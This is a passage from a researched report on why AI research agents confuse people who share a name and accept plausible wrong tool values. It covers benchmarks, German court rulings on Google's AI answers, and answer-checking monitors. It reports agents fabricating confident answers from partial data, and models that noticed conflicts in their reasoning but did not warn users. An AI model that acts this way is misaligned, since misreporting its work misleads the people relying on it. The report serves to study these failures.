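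Harzing objects to singling out Google Scholar for merging different people's records. Researchers own their Google Scholar profiles and can stop automatic additions in about 20 seconds, whereas Scopus and Web of Science create profiles automatically and also merge people. Her main example is Essential Science Indicators, a Clarivate product that ranks the most cited 1% of researchers and identifies them by surname and initials. In the December 2025 edition, "Y Wang" was credited with 40 articles a day, and more than 2,000 of the supposed individuals were credited with at least one a day.

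Clarivate warns in the help file that one entry may represent several people, and suggests that looking at a single field may help. Harzing tried this with economics and business, where the 100 most productive entries still averaged 34 papers a year. The most productive entries in that field also had relatively few citations per paper. She believes many combined entries join one or a few highly cited researchers to a large number of less cited ones.

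An agent would rarely look up an h-index in Essential Science Indicators, and 40 articles a day is too absurd to be a dangerous error. A profile that merges just two people is much harder to notice. If it combines one chemist's 60 papers with another's 40, the total of 100 looks ordinary.

### How language models handle namesakes' documents

If the agent keeps the profiles of several namesakes and gives them all to its language model, the model has to avoid mixing up the people. Two research groups tested this in 2024 with models that are now several generations old.

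*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tests language models on names that Wikipedia lists as shared by different people, places or things. Language models wrote its 36,098 questions, which have a different answer for each entity with the same name, and the tested models received passages about up to five of those entities. One question was when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama2-7b combined them into one senator who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. GPT-3.5 gave Felix's dates but left out his first name, so a reader who meant Joseph would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

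A complete answer gave every person's value and identified whose it was. A partial answer did this for only some of the people. An ambiguous answer gave one value without making clear whose it was, and a merged answer mixed several people's values. The table shows GPT-4's results on 500 questions, with and without two worked examples in the instructions.

| GPT-4's answer | No examples | Two examples |
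|---|---|---|
| Complete | 38.9% | 58.6% |
| Partial | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| Merged | 21.0% | 12.8% |
| Ambiguous | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| No answer | 3.1% | 1.2% |

Without examples, all five models merged people in 19% to 23% of answers. On a 0-to-1 scale for giving the right answer with the right identity, they scored 0.76 to 0.84 when they had just one relevant passage, but 0.23 to 0.47 when they had passages about several namesakes, so poor reading alone doesn't explain the errors. At least 84% of the words in their answers came from the passages, so the merged answers were largely accurate material about different people.

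*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar drop. Its test, WhoQA, has 5,152 questions about facts such as occupations and dates of birth. One question asks for the occupation of George Washington, a name shared by the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. An answer counted as correct only if it covered all the people in the documents.

The eleven models answered 92% to 98% of the questions correctly when they saw one person's document at a time. When they saw all the documents together, without a warning that these were about different people, accuracy fell to between 10% and 84%. Ten of the models also received a version with a warning and some examples, and scored between 34% and 86%. The strongest model, Llama 3 70B, improved only from 84% to 86%, while Qwen1.5 72B improved from 28% to 67%.

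A model with a low score on WhoQA may have declined to answer rather than picked the wrong person. Pham and colleagues read up to 100 answers per model from questions where the model had missed every correct answer. GPT-3.5 had declined to answer in 99% of them, often pointing out that several people had the name and asking which one the user meant, which would be a good response from a research agent. Qwen1.5 72B declined in only 8% of its cases and often chose one person without mentioning the others. An agent that does this can put the wrong person's details in a spreadsheet.

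Pham and colleagues also suggest that models notice a conflict more easily when there are more conflicting answers, but their results only partly support this. Without a warning, six of the models did better on questions with more than four different answers, and four did worse.

Neither test quite matches a research agent's job. The questions were deliberately ambiguous, so the best answer covered everyone with the name, whereas a requester who gives a university and a field wants one particular person. The tests also supplied documents about all the namesakes, but an agent that opens only one profile gives its model no way to detect the others.

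### Two professors, and a publisher with someone else's reputation

Two German court cases from 2026 involve more recent systems, both of them part of Google Search.

*Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, by the lawyer Pfitzer (2026), describes a case from Aachen in which Google's AI Mode, which writes its own answers to searches, confused two former professors. One was a doctor who had been a chief physician and professor at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. In August, a colleague told him about the answer AI Mode gave to a search for his name together with "Freistellung", the German word for releasing an employee from their duties. According to that answer, he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment disputes. All of this concerned the other professor.

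The doctor complained to Google the same day, and his lawyers sent a formal warning in September, but Google took no action. On 24 September the regional court in Aachen issued an interim order against three versions of the text. The doctor had given a sworn statement, and the judges already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else.

Pfitzer doesn't say whether the two men share a name, so this may not strictly be a namesake case, but it resembles the missing-profile problem. The doctor had never been suspended, so any record the system found of a professor's suspension had to be about someone else. Adding "Freistellung" to the search probably made such records more likely to appear, although the sequence Pfitzer describes doesn't establish how the error arose.

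Google's AI Overview, the summary above the ordinary search results, linked a publisher to firms it had nothing to do with. The case is described in a court document from LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich. In January 2026, someone searched for "Verlagshaus24", the publisher's online shop, together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), which Google had suggested. The overview's answer was yes, and it connected the shop to subscription traps, a "Medienverlag 24" and a company called SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH. Six days later, a similar search produced the claim that Verlagshaus24 was "also known as" Medienverlag24 and that customers received unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

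The two names differ, but both contain "Verlag", the German for publisher, and end in 24, which may be why the system treated them as one business. The overview cited a law firm's warning, but that article didn't mention the publisher. The court found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher to the other business or accused it of frequently changing its name.

Google pointed out that the shop had bad reviews, including complaints about subscriptions that customers had paid for and not received. So the overview may have mixed genuine complaints about the publisher with accusations against other firms, much as Llama2-7b mixed the two senators. The court replied that the reviews didn't prove the complaints true and contained no reliable evidence of subscription traps or of a link to the other firms. It accepted a sworn statement, which Google hadn't rebutted, that there was no connection.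 After the publisher complained, Google's overviews changed, and some warned users not to confuse the two businesses.

Both courts treated the AI text as Google's own statement, not as a list of other people's pages, and held Google responsible for it. Both decisions came in interim proceedings, and the Munich one was not yet final when Sonntagsblatt's *Landgericht München* reported it. A Berlin court ruled in Google's favour, but in a dispute that did not concern mistaken identity. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor objected to AI answers about imitations of its brands. According to kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*, the answers did not infringe the trade marks, and the unfair-competition claims failed because the distributor and Google were not competitors.

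## Why agents accept wrong values that look right

An agent could still question a value it took from a misread page or a namesake's profile. Researchers who deliberately broke agents' tools found that agents often fail to question wrong values, especially plausible ones.

### What makes a value plausible

A value is plausible if it has the right type, lies in the usual range for its field, and fits the surrounding text. A plausible h-index is a whole number, rarely above 100, that appears next to the label "h-index" on a page with the right name at the top.

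| Recorded h-index | Origin | Right type | Usual range | Fits the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | The correct cell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 26 | The "Since 2021" column | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 19 | A namesake's profile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4,812 | The citation count | Yes | No | Only in a scrambled table |

None of these properties depends on whose number it is. Every researcher's h-index is a whole number, and the usual range applies to researchers in general. The surrounding text comes from the same page as the value, so a namesake's 19 appears beside the right name and label, just as the 33 does.

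Plausibility is therefore a weak clue, and we can measure how weak with the method for weighing clues about identity. Suppose a faulty parser picks a number at random from the invented profile's metrics table. The table has seven numbers, counting the year in the heading. Six are wrong, and three of those (26, 41 and 38) are plausible. Since the correct value is always plausible, a plausible result doubles the odds that the parser picked the correct number. If the possible error is a namesake's profile instead, a plausible h-index multiplies the odds that the profile is the right one by only about 1, because nearly every namesake's h-index is plausible too.

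In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how much plausibility affects what agents accept. (This study is separate from *LiveWeb-IE*, whose first author is also called Yang.) They gave 14 models 418 factual questions and a web search tool, and had another model rewrite the search results to contain a wrong answer. For a question whose correct answer was the current German chancellor, the plausible wrong answer was a former chancellor, Olaf Scholz; the unrelated one was the number 11; and the invented one was "Teslan Fengrave".

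On average, agents that saw the plausible wrong answer adopted it 68.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for invented answers and 12.6% for unrelated ones. This fits the definition above, because unrelated answers often had the wrong type and invented numbers were far outside the usual range, such as the year 54543 instead of 1971.

Agents even gave up correct answers they knew. Models adopted the plausible wrong answer 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

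A model is unlikely to have memorised an ordinary researcher's current h-index, so it has even less to check the page against. In the same experiment, agents adopted plausible wrong answers 60% of the time for facts that never change and 77% of the time for facts that change quickly.

### Failures without an error message

When a tool times out, the agent gets an error message and can try something else, but a silent failure gives no such signal. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a production system in which an agent mistook a stored error page for real content and wrote a confident analysis based on it. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of that system's silent failures.

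The finding that language models trust silently failing tools too much goes back to *Tools Fail*, by Sun, Min and colleagues (2024). They gave five models arithmetic problems along with a broken calculator's output, which had a wrong digit, the wrong magnitude or the wrong sign. The models tended to copy the wrong result and make up a justification for it, and many did far worse than without a calculator.

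Most of the models did better with a short warning that the tool could be wrong and a request to verify its output. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81%, with step-by-step reasoning in both cases. The models also found errors more easily in problems they could solve on their own. Errors should therefore be easier to catch in arithmetic than in an h-index, because a model can work out 9 × (20 + 7) itself but needs a list of papers and their citation counts to calculate an h-index.

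*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much difference an error message makes. In 1,920 trials, six models performed 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a trading interface and a travel booking service. In most trials, software interfered with one tool call, either returning an error (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter) or letting the call succeed and altering the result. The alteration could remove an item from a list, replace a field, or change a number by 20% to 60%. For comparison, the wrong h-indices of 26 and 19 are 21% and 42% below the correct 33.

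| What the tool returned | Trials analysed | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A normal result | 306 | 26.8% |

The last row shows that agents often reported problems when the call had worked. If they would have done so at the same rate whatever the tool returned, they really recognised only about 44% of the plausible wrong values, compared with 88% of the explicit errors.

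For both figures, a language model read each agent's response and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human's on 86% of 92 trials. An agent that had doubts but didn't mention them counted as not noticing.

The rate for research agents is probably lower. Kraishan's examples of detectable errors include a fuel level above the tank's capacity and a stock symbol that doesn't match the company in the request. Each contradicts something the agent already knows. An agent can notice that an h-index of 19 is wrong only if it knows something else about the researcher and compares that with the profile.

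### Partial data and confident answers

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, looked at agents' final answers instead of their immediate reactions. They built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server, and set up nine kinds of fault. Four agents, based on DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, worked on 30 tasks over 2,100 runs that each had a planned fault.

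Kaynar and colleagues call an answer fabricated if it states wrong or unsupported values as fact. Their definition is broader than Zhan and colleagues' because it includes wrong answers based on data that the agent did retrieve. In one run, an agent received only half the rows of a table and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct total was 48,750.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Admitted failure |
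|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Agents that were denied access rarely completed the task, but most of them said so. Agents given partial data fabricated far more often, and the 38.3% figure probably understates the effect, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered. In some of those runs, for instance, the result already had only one row.

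To check that the tool's output caused the fabrication, the team kept the fault at the same point in each task and varied only that output. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, in about 20% when it returned an empty result, and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

They call this behaviour "silent ingestion": the agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7% of runs. When the data was partial or malformed, 91% of agents repeated the call at most once. A repeat would have returned faulty data again, much as rereading a profile with the same faulty converter would return the same wrong column.

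People can sometimes recover an answer from damaged data when models can't. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) found that altering a tool's output hurt every tested model more than any other kind of disturbance. A human judged the correct answer at least partly recoverable in 68% of 60 cases with missing evidence. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in 28% of all 144 such cases.

### Do reasoning and warnings help?

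Studies disagree about whether reasoning helps. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat faults as problems. They were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, but no more likely to recover. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing step-by-step reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%. In a search test by Yang and colleagues, the larger Qwen3 model adopted plausible wrong answers 75.7% of the time without reasoning and 57.7% with it.

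This may be partly because Kraishan counted what agents said about a result, while the other two teams looked at the final answer. Yang and colleagues also read the reasoning of two Qwen3 models in runs where the models had adopted a wrong result from a tampered code tool. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of runs for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, and it contained the correct value in well over half. Some of those conflicts may have been about rounding or formatting. Still, the smaller model never warned the user, and the larger did so in only 7% of runs.

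If a model's doubts appear in its reasoning but not in its reply, Kraishan's method could count the model as not noticing. Qwen showed the largest drop in his comparison, 16.6 points, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Three pairs of models are too few to support a general claim about reasoning.

Agents rarely warn the user that a value may be wrong. Across Yang and colleagues' search and code tasks, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a wrong value from a tool included a warning. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the figure was 1.5%.

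Telling agents to be careful has had mixed results. Kraishan added a line asking two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after each call whether the result was what they expected. The models noticed 60.6% of the plausible wrong values without the line and 59.6% with it. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to fabricate. Fabrication fell overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, but rose from 38% to 40% when the data was partial. An agent that treats its data as complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

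A prompt that warned of possible failures worked much better in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on ToolMaze, a benchmark with 270 simulated tools. When a tool returned a well-formed but wrong result on its first call only, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 5.75% to 27.75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 6.75% to 43.25%. Without faults, both models succeeded in more than two-thirds of tasks.

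Plausibility may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues give a negative stock count as an example of a silent failure, and an agent told to look for faults can recognise that as impossible. Yang and colleagues tested three cautionary prompts against plausible wrong search results, and all had small effects. The best one told agents to compare results with what they already knew. It lowered adoption of the wrong results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9% when the search results were correct. The studies differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

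### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor, a second program that watches the agent and can send back its final answer. The monitor uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents use.

Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews each step the agent takes. It looks for patterns such as repeating a call that can't succeed or drifting away from the task, and it can send the agent up to five instructions per run. It then checks the final answer in four ways:

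- Grounding: a program extracts the main values from the answer and searches for them in everything the tools returned. If none of them appears, it rejects the answer.
- Restating: if the answer contains no value that the program can check, it asks the agent to restate its result.
- Recomputing: if the task calls for a sum, an average or a count, the program calculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match. This happens before the grounding check can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's output.
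- Drift: a language model checks the remaining answers, but only for whether they address a materially different question from the one in the task.

A rejection tells the agent what to correct and lets it resubmit once, so a mistaken rejection need not ruin a correct answer.

With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without its drift check, the figures were 13.4% and 54.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less with the full monitor but also gave fewer correct answers. The recomputing check sometimes used a wrong interpretation of the task and rejected correct results, so a better version might help more.

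An earlier version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model could not verify most of what it was judging, whereas a program can reliably tell whether a number appears in a tool's output.

### What the monitor would do with a wrong h-index

Judging from its design, the monitor would probably let both mis-grabs and wrong-entity matches through, but Kaynar and colleagues did not test it on either.

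Suppose the agent reports 26, the recent h-index, as the all-years figure. The page loaded normally, so no error triggers the monitor's review. Even if an unrelated timeout had triggered it earlier, the grounding check would pass 26 because it appears in the profile's text. The answer contains a value, so the agent wouldn't have to restate it, and the task doesn't ask for a sum, an average or a count. The drift check might catch the error if the answer mentioned "since 2021", but the agent has probably dropped those words, and without them the answer appears to address the question exactly.

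A namesake's h-index of 19 would pass for the same reasons, since the number appears in a tool's output on a page with the right name. The grounding check could catch an h-index that the agent made up, or one with a dropped digit, as long as the wrong number didn't appear elsewhere in the tools' output.

The monitor's results with partial data support this inference, since a total calculated from half the rows is also based on real tool output. Fabrication with that fault fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and it was 40.7% without the drift check. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs.

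The monitor built by Panthi and Abdelfattah checks every tool result, even when the tool reports no error, against rules learned from normal runs, such as that a price must be positive. If a result breaks a rule, the monitor adds a notice that identifies the rule and lists other tools the agent could try. On difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, this raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The list of tools was essential, because agents that received a warning without it did no better than agents without a monitor.

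Both 26 and 19 pass rules that check a single number, though rules that relate several numbers can catch some retrieval errors. Panthi and Abdelfattah also use rules that require a result to repeat a value from the request. If that value is the researcher's name, the profile of another person with the same name also passes.

### Stronger models and real web pages

The experiments by Kraishan and by Kaynar and colleagues have two limits. Their agents did not use the strongest models of late 2026, although Kaynar and colleagues did use Claude Opus 5.5, but only to grade answers. Both studies also put faults into sandboxed tools instead of having agents read live web pages. Other experiments reduce one limit or the other, but none fully removes both.

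Yang and colleagues repeated their search test with four stronger models on 90 questions. The table below shows the results for plausible wrong answers. The last column covers only questions the model had answered correctly without searching.

| Model | Adopted the wrong answer | Adopted it despite knowing the right one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
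| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

Each figure in the middle column has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points, so the test can't rank the models. It does show that the problem isn't limited to small or old models, though newer ones have since overtaken all four.

The search results came from real websites, but the team removed the correct answer from everything the agent saw, so searching again could not turn it up. When an agent reads the wrong column of a profile, the correct number is usually still on the page, and the agent could find it by checking again carefully. The test may therefore exaggerate the problem, but it may also understate it, because the four models correctly answered 59% to 76% of the questions without searching, and they would get far fewer researchers' h-indices right that way.

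In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four miniature internets with 15,476 articles about invented events and organisations, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They placed one convincing false article at the top of the agent's first search results. Several other articles had the correct information, and the agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds.

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% in a test with false articles. Agents rarely searched more when sources conflicted, and they remained highly confident in their wrong answers. GPT-5 was among the newest of the six models tested, so the result may not hold for current ones. The false articles also contained made-up studies and statistics intended to mislead, whereas a namesake's profile is a genuine page about someone else. But other articles on the same subject could contradict the false ones, while two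 namesakes' profiles don't contradict each other because they can both be correct.

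## Why checks without ground truth miss these errors

If agents don't reliably question wrong values, a separate check might catch them, but the checker usually doesn't have the correct value either. People ask agents to look up values they don't already have, such as a researcher's h-index.

The case against relying on such checks has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Without the true value, a checker can compare a recorded value only with its source, with other sources or runs, or with the model's own confidence.
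2. Each of these comparisons can succeed while the value is wrong.
3. So passing them does not establish that the value is correct.

### The oracle problem in software testing

Software testers have the same difficulty when they don't know what a program should output. A test oracle is a procedure that separates correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, and testers call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on it going back to 1978. The review quotes the computer scientist Weyuker on "non-testable programs", which, like research agents, are written "in order to determine the answer in the first place".

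Barr and colleagues define ground truth as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer and is hardly ever available. They call a real oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct by that standard, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In these terms, the argument's conclusion is that checks without ground truth are not sound.

Some checks without ground truth are complete, meaning they never reject a correct value, but they can still accept wrong ones. For example, a check that the h-index doesn't exceed the number of papers wrongly accepts 26 as the all-years h-index of the invented researcher, who has 96 papers. Other checks are neither complete nor sound. A check that requires Google Scholar and Scopus to agree will reject a correct h-index of 33 if Scopus gives 26, and will accept a namesake's h-index if both databases give the same value.

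Testers often make do with a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to do the same job. If the two outputs differ, at least one program has a fault. With several programs, testers can take a vote. Running a research agent twice, or two different agents, applies the same idea.

### Comparisons that the first premise leaves out

Testers also use metamorphic relations, which connect a program's outputs for different inputs and can be checked without a second program or a source. For example, e^0.3 times e^−0.3 must equal 1. If a program's two results don't multiply to 1, it has a fault, and testers can tell this without knowing the value of e^0.3. Barr and colleagues describe a similar test of search engines: a search for pages that match either of two queries must return at least as many pages as a search for one of them.

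A checker can do this with a research agent by asking it for a researcher's all-years and recent h-indices. The recent one counts only some of the citations that the all-years one counts, so it can't be higher. If the agent's parser has swapped the columns, it will return 26 for all years and 33 for recent years, and the checker can detect the error without knowing either correct value. The checker can also test relations between values in a single record, such as h squared being no larger than the total citations. Engineers call a relation that must always hold an invariant.

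The first premise is therefore false as worded, but the checks would still miss errors if these relations were added to its list. A namesake's h-indexes of 19 for all years and 15 for recent years satisfy every relation, because they are a real person's numbers.

Tools can also infer invariants from a program's runs. The tool Daikon runs a program on many inputs and keeps the candidate rules that no run has violated, much as Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor learns its rules from normal runs. Barr and colleagues class the result as an unsound oracle, because a rule may have held in every run by chance. In one study they cite, people checking the rules that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

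More seriously, the argument leaves out the request itself. If the requester names a university, the checker has some ground truth about the person, though not about the h-index. Comparing that university with the one on the profile gives evidence about whose h-index the agent read, and this evidence is stronger when fewer people with the same name work there. The argument therefore applies to checks of the value, but not to checks of the person's identity. It also doesn't apply if someone looks up a few of the values by hand, because that provides ground truth.

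### When the source supports every fact

For a mis-grab, whether the source appears to support the claim depends on how carefully the checker reads. A search of the invented profile will find 26, but a checker that reads the column heading will see that 26 is the all-years h-index and reject it, unless the claim no longer specifies the period or the converted text has lost the heading. Careful reading doesn't help with a wrong-entity match, because the namesake's profile does support the recorded number.

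Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, show how this affects FActScore, a common measure of whether a generated text is accurate. Min and colleagues introduced it in 2023. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and a checker looks for support for each fact separately. FActScore is the share of facts that have support. Let A be the list of facts, |A| the number of them, and C the whole knowledge source, usually Wikipedia. Let s(a, C) be 1 if something in C supports fact a, and 0 if nothing does. Then:

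FActScore = (1 / |A|) × Σ s(a, C), summed over every fact a in A

FActScore can miss these errors because it checks every fact against the whole knowledge source, C. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer named Dick Hanley, and the death year is that of another Dick Hanley, known for American football. The biography describes a man who never existed, but its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it.

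Chiang and Lee corrected this with D-FActScore. It first sorts the facts into groups, putting two facts together if a reader with no other knowledge could think they were about the same individual. For each group, it then finds the entity that best matches the facts and accepts support only from that entity's page, written Cᵢ for group i:

D-FActScore = (1 / |A|) × Σ s(a, Cᵢ), summed over every group i and every fact a in it

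A reader would take the whole Hanley biography to be about one man, so all its facts form a single group. If the swimmer's page matches best, the facts about the other man count as unsupported. In another example from the same paper, a model combined three people called John Hemming. It gave one of them, a historian and explorer, the second man's school and the third man's physics degree. That biography scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

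To see how often models do this, Chiang and Lee took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles about people or things that share a name. The names in this set, called AmbigBio, belonged to 4.6 entities each on average. For each name, a search program retrieved five short Wikipedia passages, and each of five language models wrote a biography from them. People scored 100 biographies from each of three models, while an automatic method based on GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT scored all 500 from every model. Each cell below gives FActScore first and D-FActScore second.

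| Model | Scored by people (100 biographies) | Scored automatically (500 biographies) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3%, 92.1% | 96.7%, 95.2% |
| Llama-2 13B | 94.8%, 78.4% | 94.6%, 86.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | – | 94.8%, 86.4% |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9%, 83.2% | 94.2%, 88.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | – | 90.0%, 87.7% |

The automatic figures probably understate the mixing. On the same 100 biographies by Llama-2 13B, people found a gap of 16.4 points between the two scores, and the automatic method found only 8.9.

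When people did the scoring, Llama-2 13B beat Tulu on FActScore but lost to it on D-FActScore. Llama-2 13B was good at copying sentences from the passages, and a copied sentence always has support, whichever person it describes. ChatGPT had the smallest gap between the two scores because it usually wrote a separate biography for each person. Its answers averaged 2.2 distinguishable biographies and 2.3 people, compared with 1.0 and 1.7 for Llama-2 13B.

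These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how often a current model would mix up two people. But the flaw in FActScore doesn't depend on the model, and it affects any method that checks facts one at a time against everything available. Chiang and Lee point out that citation recall, the share of sentences that their cited pages fully support, has the same flaw in principle. They didn't observe it because the models' citation recall was only 55% to 73%, too low to make a biography that mixes two people look well supported.

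D-FActScore can detect a mixture of people but not a complete substitution, because it compares each group of facts with the entity that matches them best. If the requester wanted the swimmer and the agent wrote only about the other Dick Hanley, the best match would be the other man's page, and the score would be 100%. An h-index of 19 from a namesake's profile would pass for the same reason.

The method also needs a source that is already divided by person, as Wikipedia is. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out which pages are about the same person. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student who has no Wikipedia page but shares a name with people on LinkedIn and Semantic Scholar, a search service for academic papers. The checker could look for links between the profiles, or for a personal homepage that links to both, but some people's pages don't provide enough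 information to match them.

### Attaching identifying details to each claim

In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) propose rewriting each claim to identify the person before checking it. For example, "Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships" becomes a claim about Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer. A page about a different Ann Jansson then no longer supports it.

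Adding too much detail causes a different problem. If the claim also includes her date of birth and her club, a page must confirm those too, and many accurate pages about her will not. Gunjal and Durrett therefore look for what they call a molecular fact, a claim that has only one possible meaning when it stands alone and, among the versions that achieve this, is supported by the most documents. For a man called Jason Martin, "rugby player" is better than "former player for the North Queensland Cowboys", because more pages about him will confirm it.

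Their program uses GPT-4 Turbo in two steps. The model first uses its internal knowledge to judge whether several people share the name, and picks a type of detail that would distinguish them, such as profession, year of birth or location. It then takes that detail from the surrounding text and adds it to the claim.

The test used 726 human-labeled claims from the AmbigBio biographies. A checking model compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of everyone who shared the subject's name. Its judgment counted as correct only if it agreed with the human label and relied on the right person's page.

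| Form of the claim | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact, unchanged | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |

The last column matters most for catching errors. About 61% of the unsupported claims still passed even when rewritten as molecular facts. The simple prompt did slightly better overall, but when Gunjal and Durrett read 25 claims from each method, they judged that 56% of the simple rewrites added more than necessary, compared with 24% of the molecular facts. Another 24% of the molecular facts were still ambiguous.

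In a separate experiment with two simpler rewriting methods, they estimated how often added detail might make a checker reject a true claim. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim that the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album was released in 2018. An article that gives the year but doesn't call the album a compilation would not support the whole rewritten claim. Depending on the method, 1.7% to 9.6% of rewritten claims had this problem.

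For a research agent, the details have to come from the request. GPT-4 Turbo takes them from the text it is checking, so if an agent has written about a namesake, the details will describe the namesake, and the namesake's pages will confirm them. The claim that the researcher at the requested university has an h-index of 19 will fail against a profile that lists a different university. However, a true claim will also fail if the right person has moved. The first step is also unreliable for ordinary researchers, since a model is unlikely to know how many people share an obscure name.

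### When two runs agree

Suppose two runs of an agent each record a wrong h-index 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If their wrong numbers match one time in ten, the runs agree on a wrong value in only 0.1% of all cases.

Now suppose that in 7% of cases both runs open the same namesake's profile. Each run is still wrong 10% of the time, but the two now agree on a wrong value in about 7% of cases.

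| | Independent errors | Same namesake's profile in 7% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81.0% | 87.1% |
| Agree on a wrong value | 0.1% | 7.0% |
| Disagree | 18.9% | 5.9% |
| Share of agreed values that are wrong | 0.12% | 7.4% |

Agreement multiplies the odds that a value is correct by 90 when errors are independent, but by only about 1.4 with the shared profile. The runs in the right-hand column also agree more often, 94% of the time compared with 81%, so frequent agreement can be a sign that the runs share their errors.

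A third run would reduce the figure for independent runs to 0.001%, because all three would have to make the same mistake by chance, but the 7% would stay the same if the third run opened the same profile.

Giving the runs different queries, search engines, page converters and models should help catch many mis-grabs. If one converter drops a table cell and another keeps it, the runs will disagree. This works less well when the right person has a better-known namesake, because the namesake's profile may come first in every search engine. Different queries help only if at least one includes a detail that distinguishes the two people.

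Repeating the same model on the same question adds little. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula in which N votes with correlation ρ count as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. It reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for a model's repeated answers to reasoning questions. With those values, ten runs count as 1.0 to 1.7 independent runs, and no number of runs would count as two. Voting removes occasional slips, but if the model's most common answer is wrong, more runs only make it look better established.

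### When sources copy each other

Checking a value on several websites may be no more independent than running an agent twice, because websites copy from one another. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions two false reports that spread across the web, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

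*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) illustrates the effect with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is entirely correct. Sources 4 and 5 are copied from source 3, with some new errors.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft | Right |
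| DeWitt | MSR | MSR | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wrong |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | Right |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA | Wrong |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington | Wrong |

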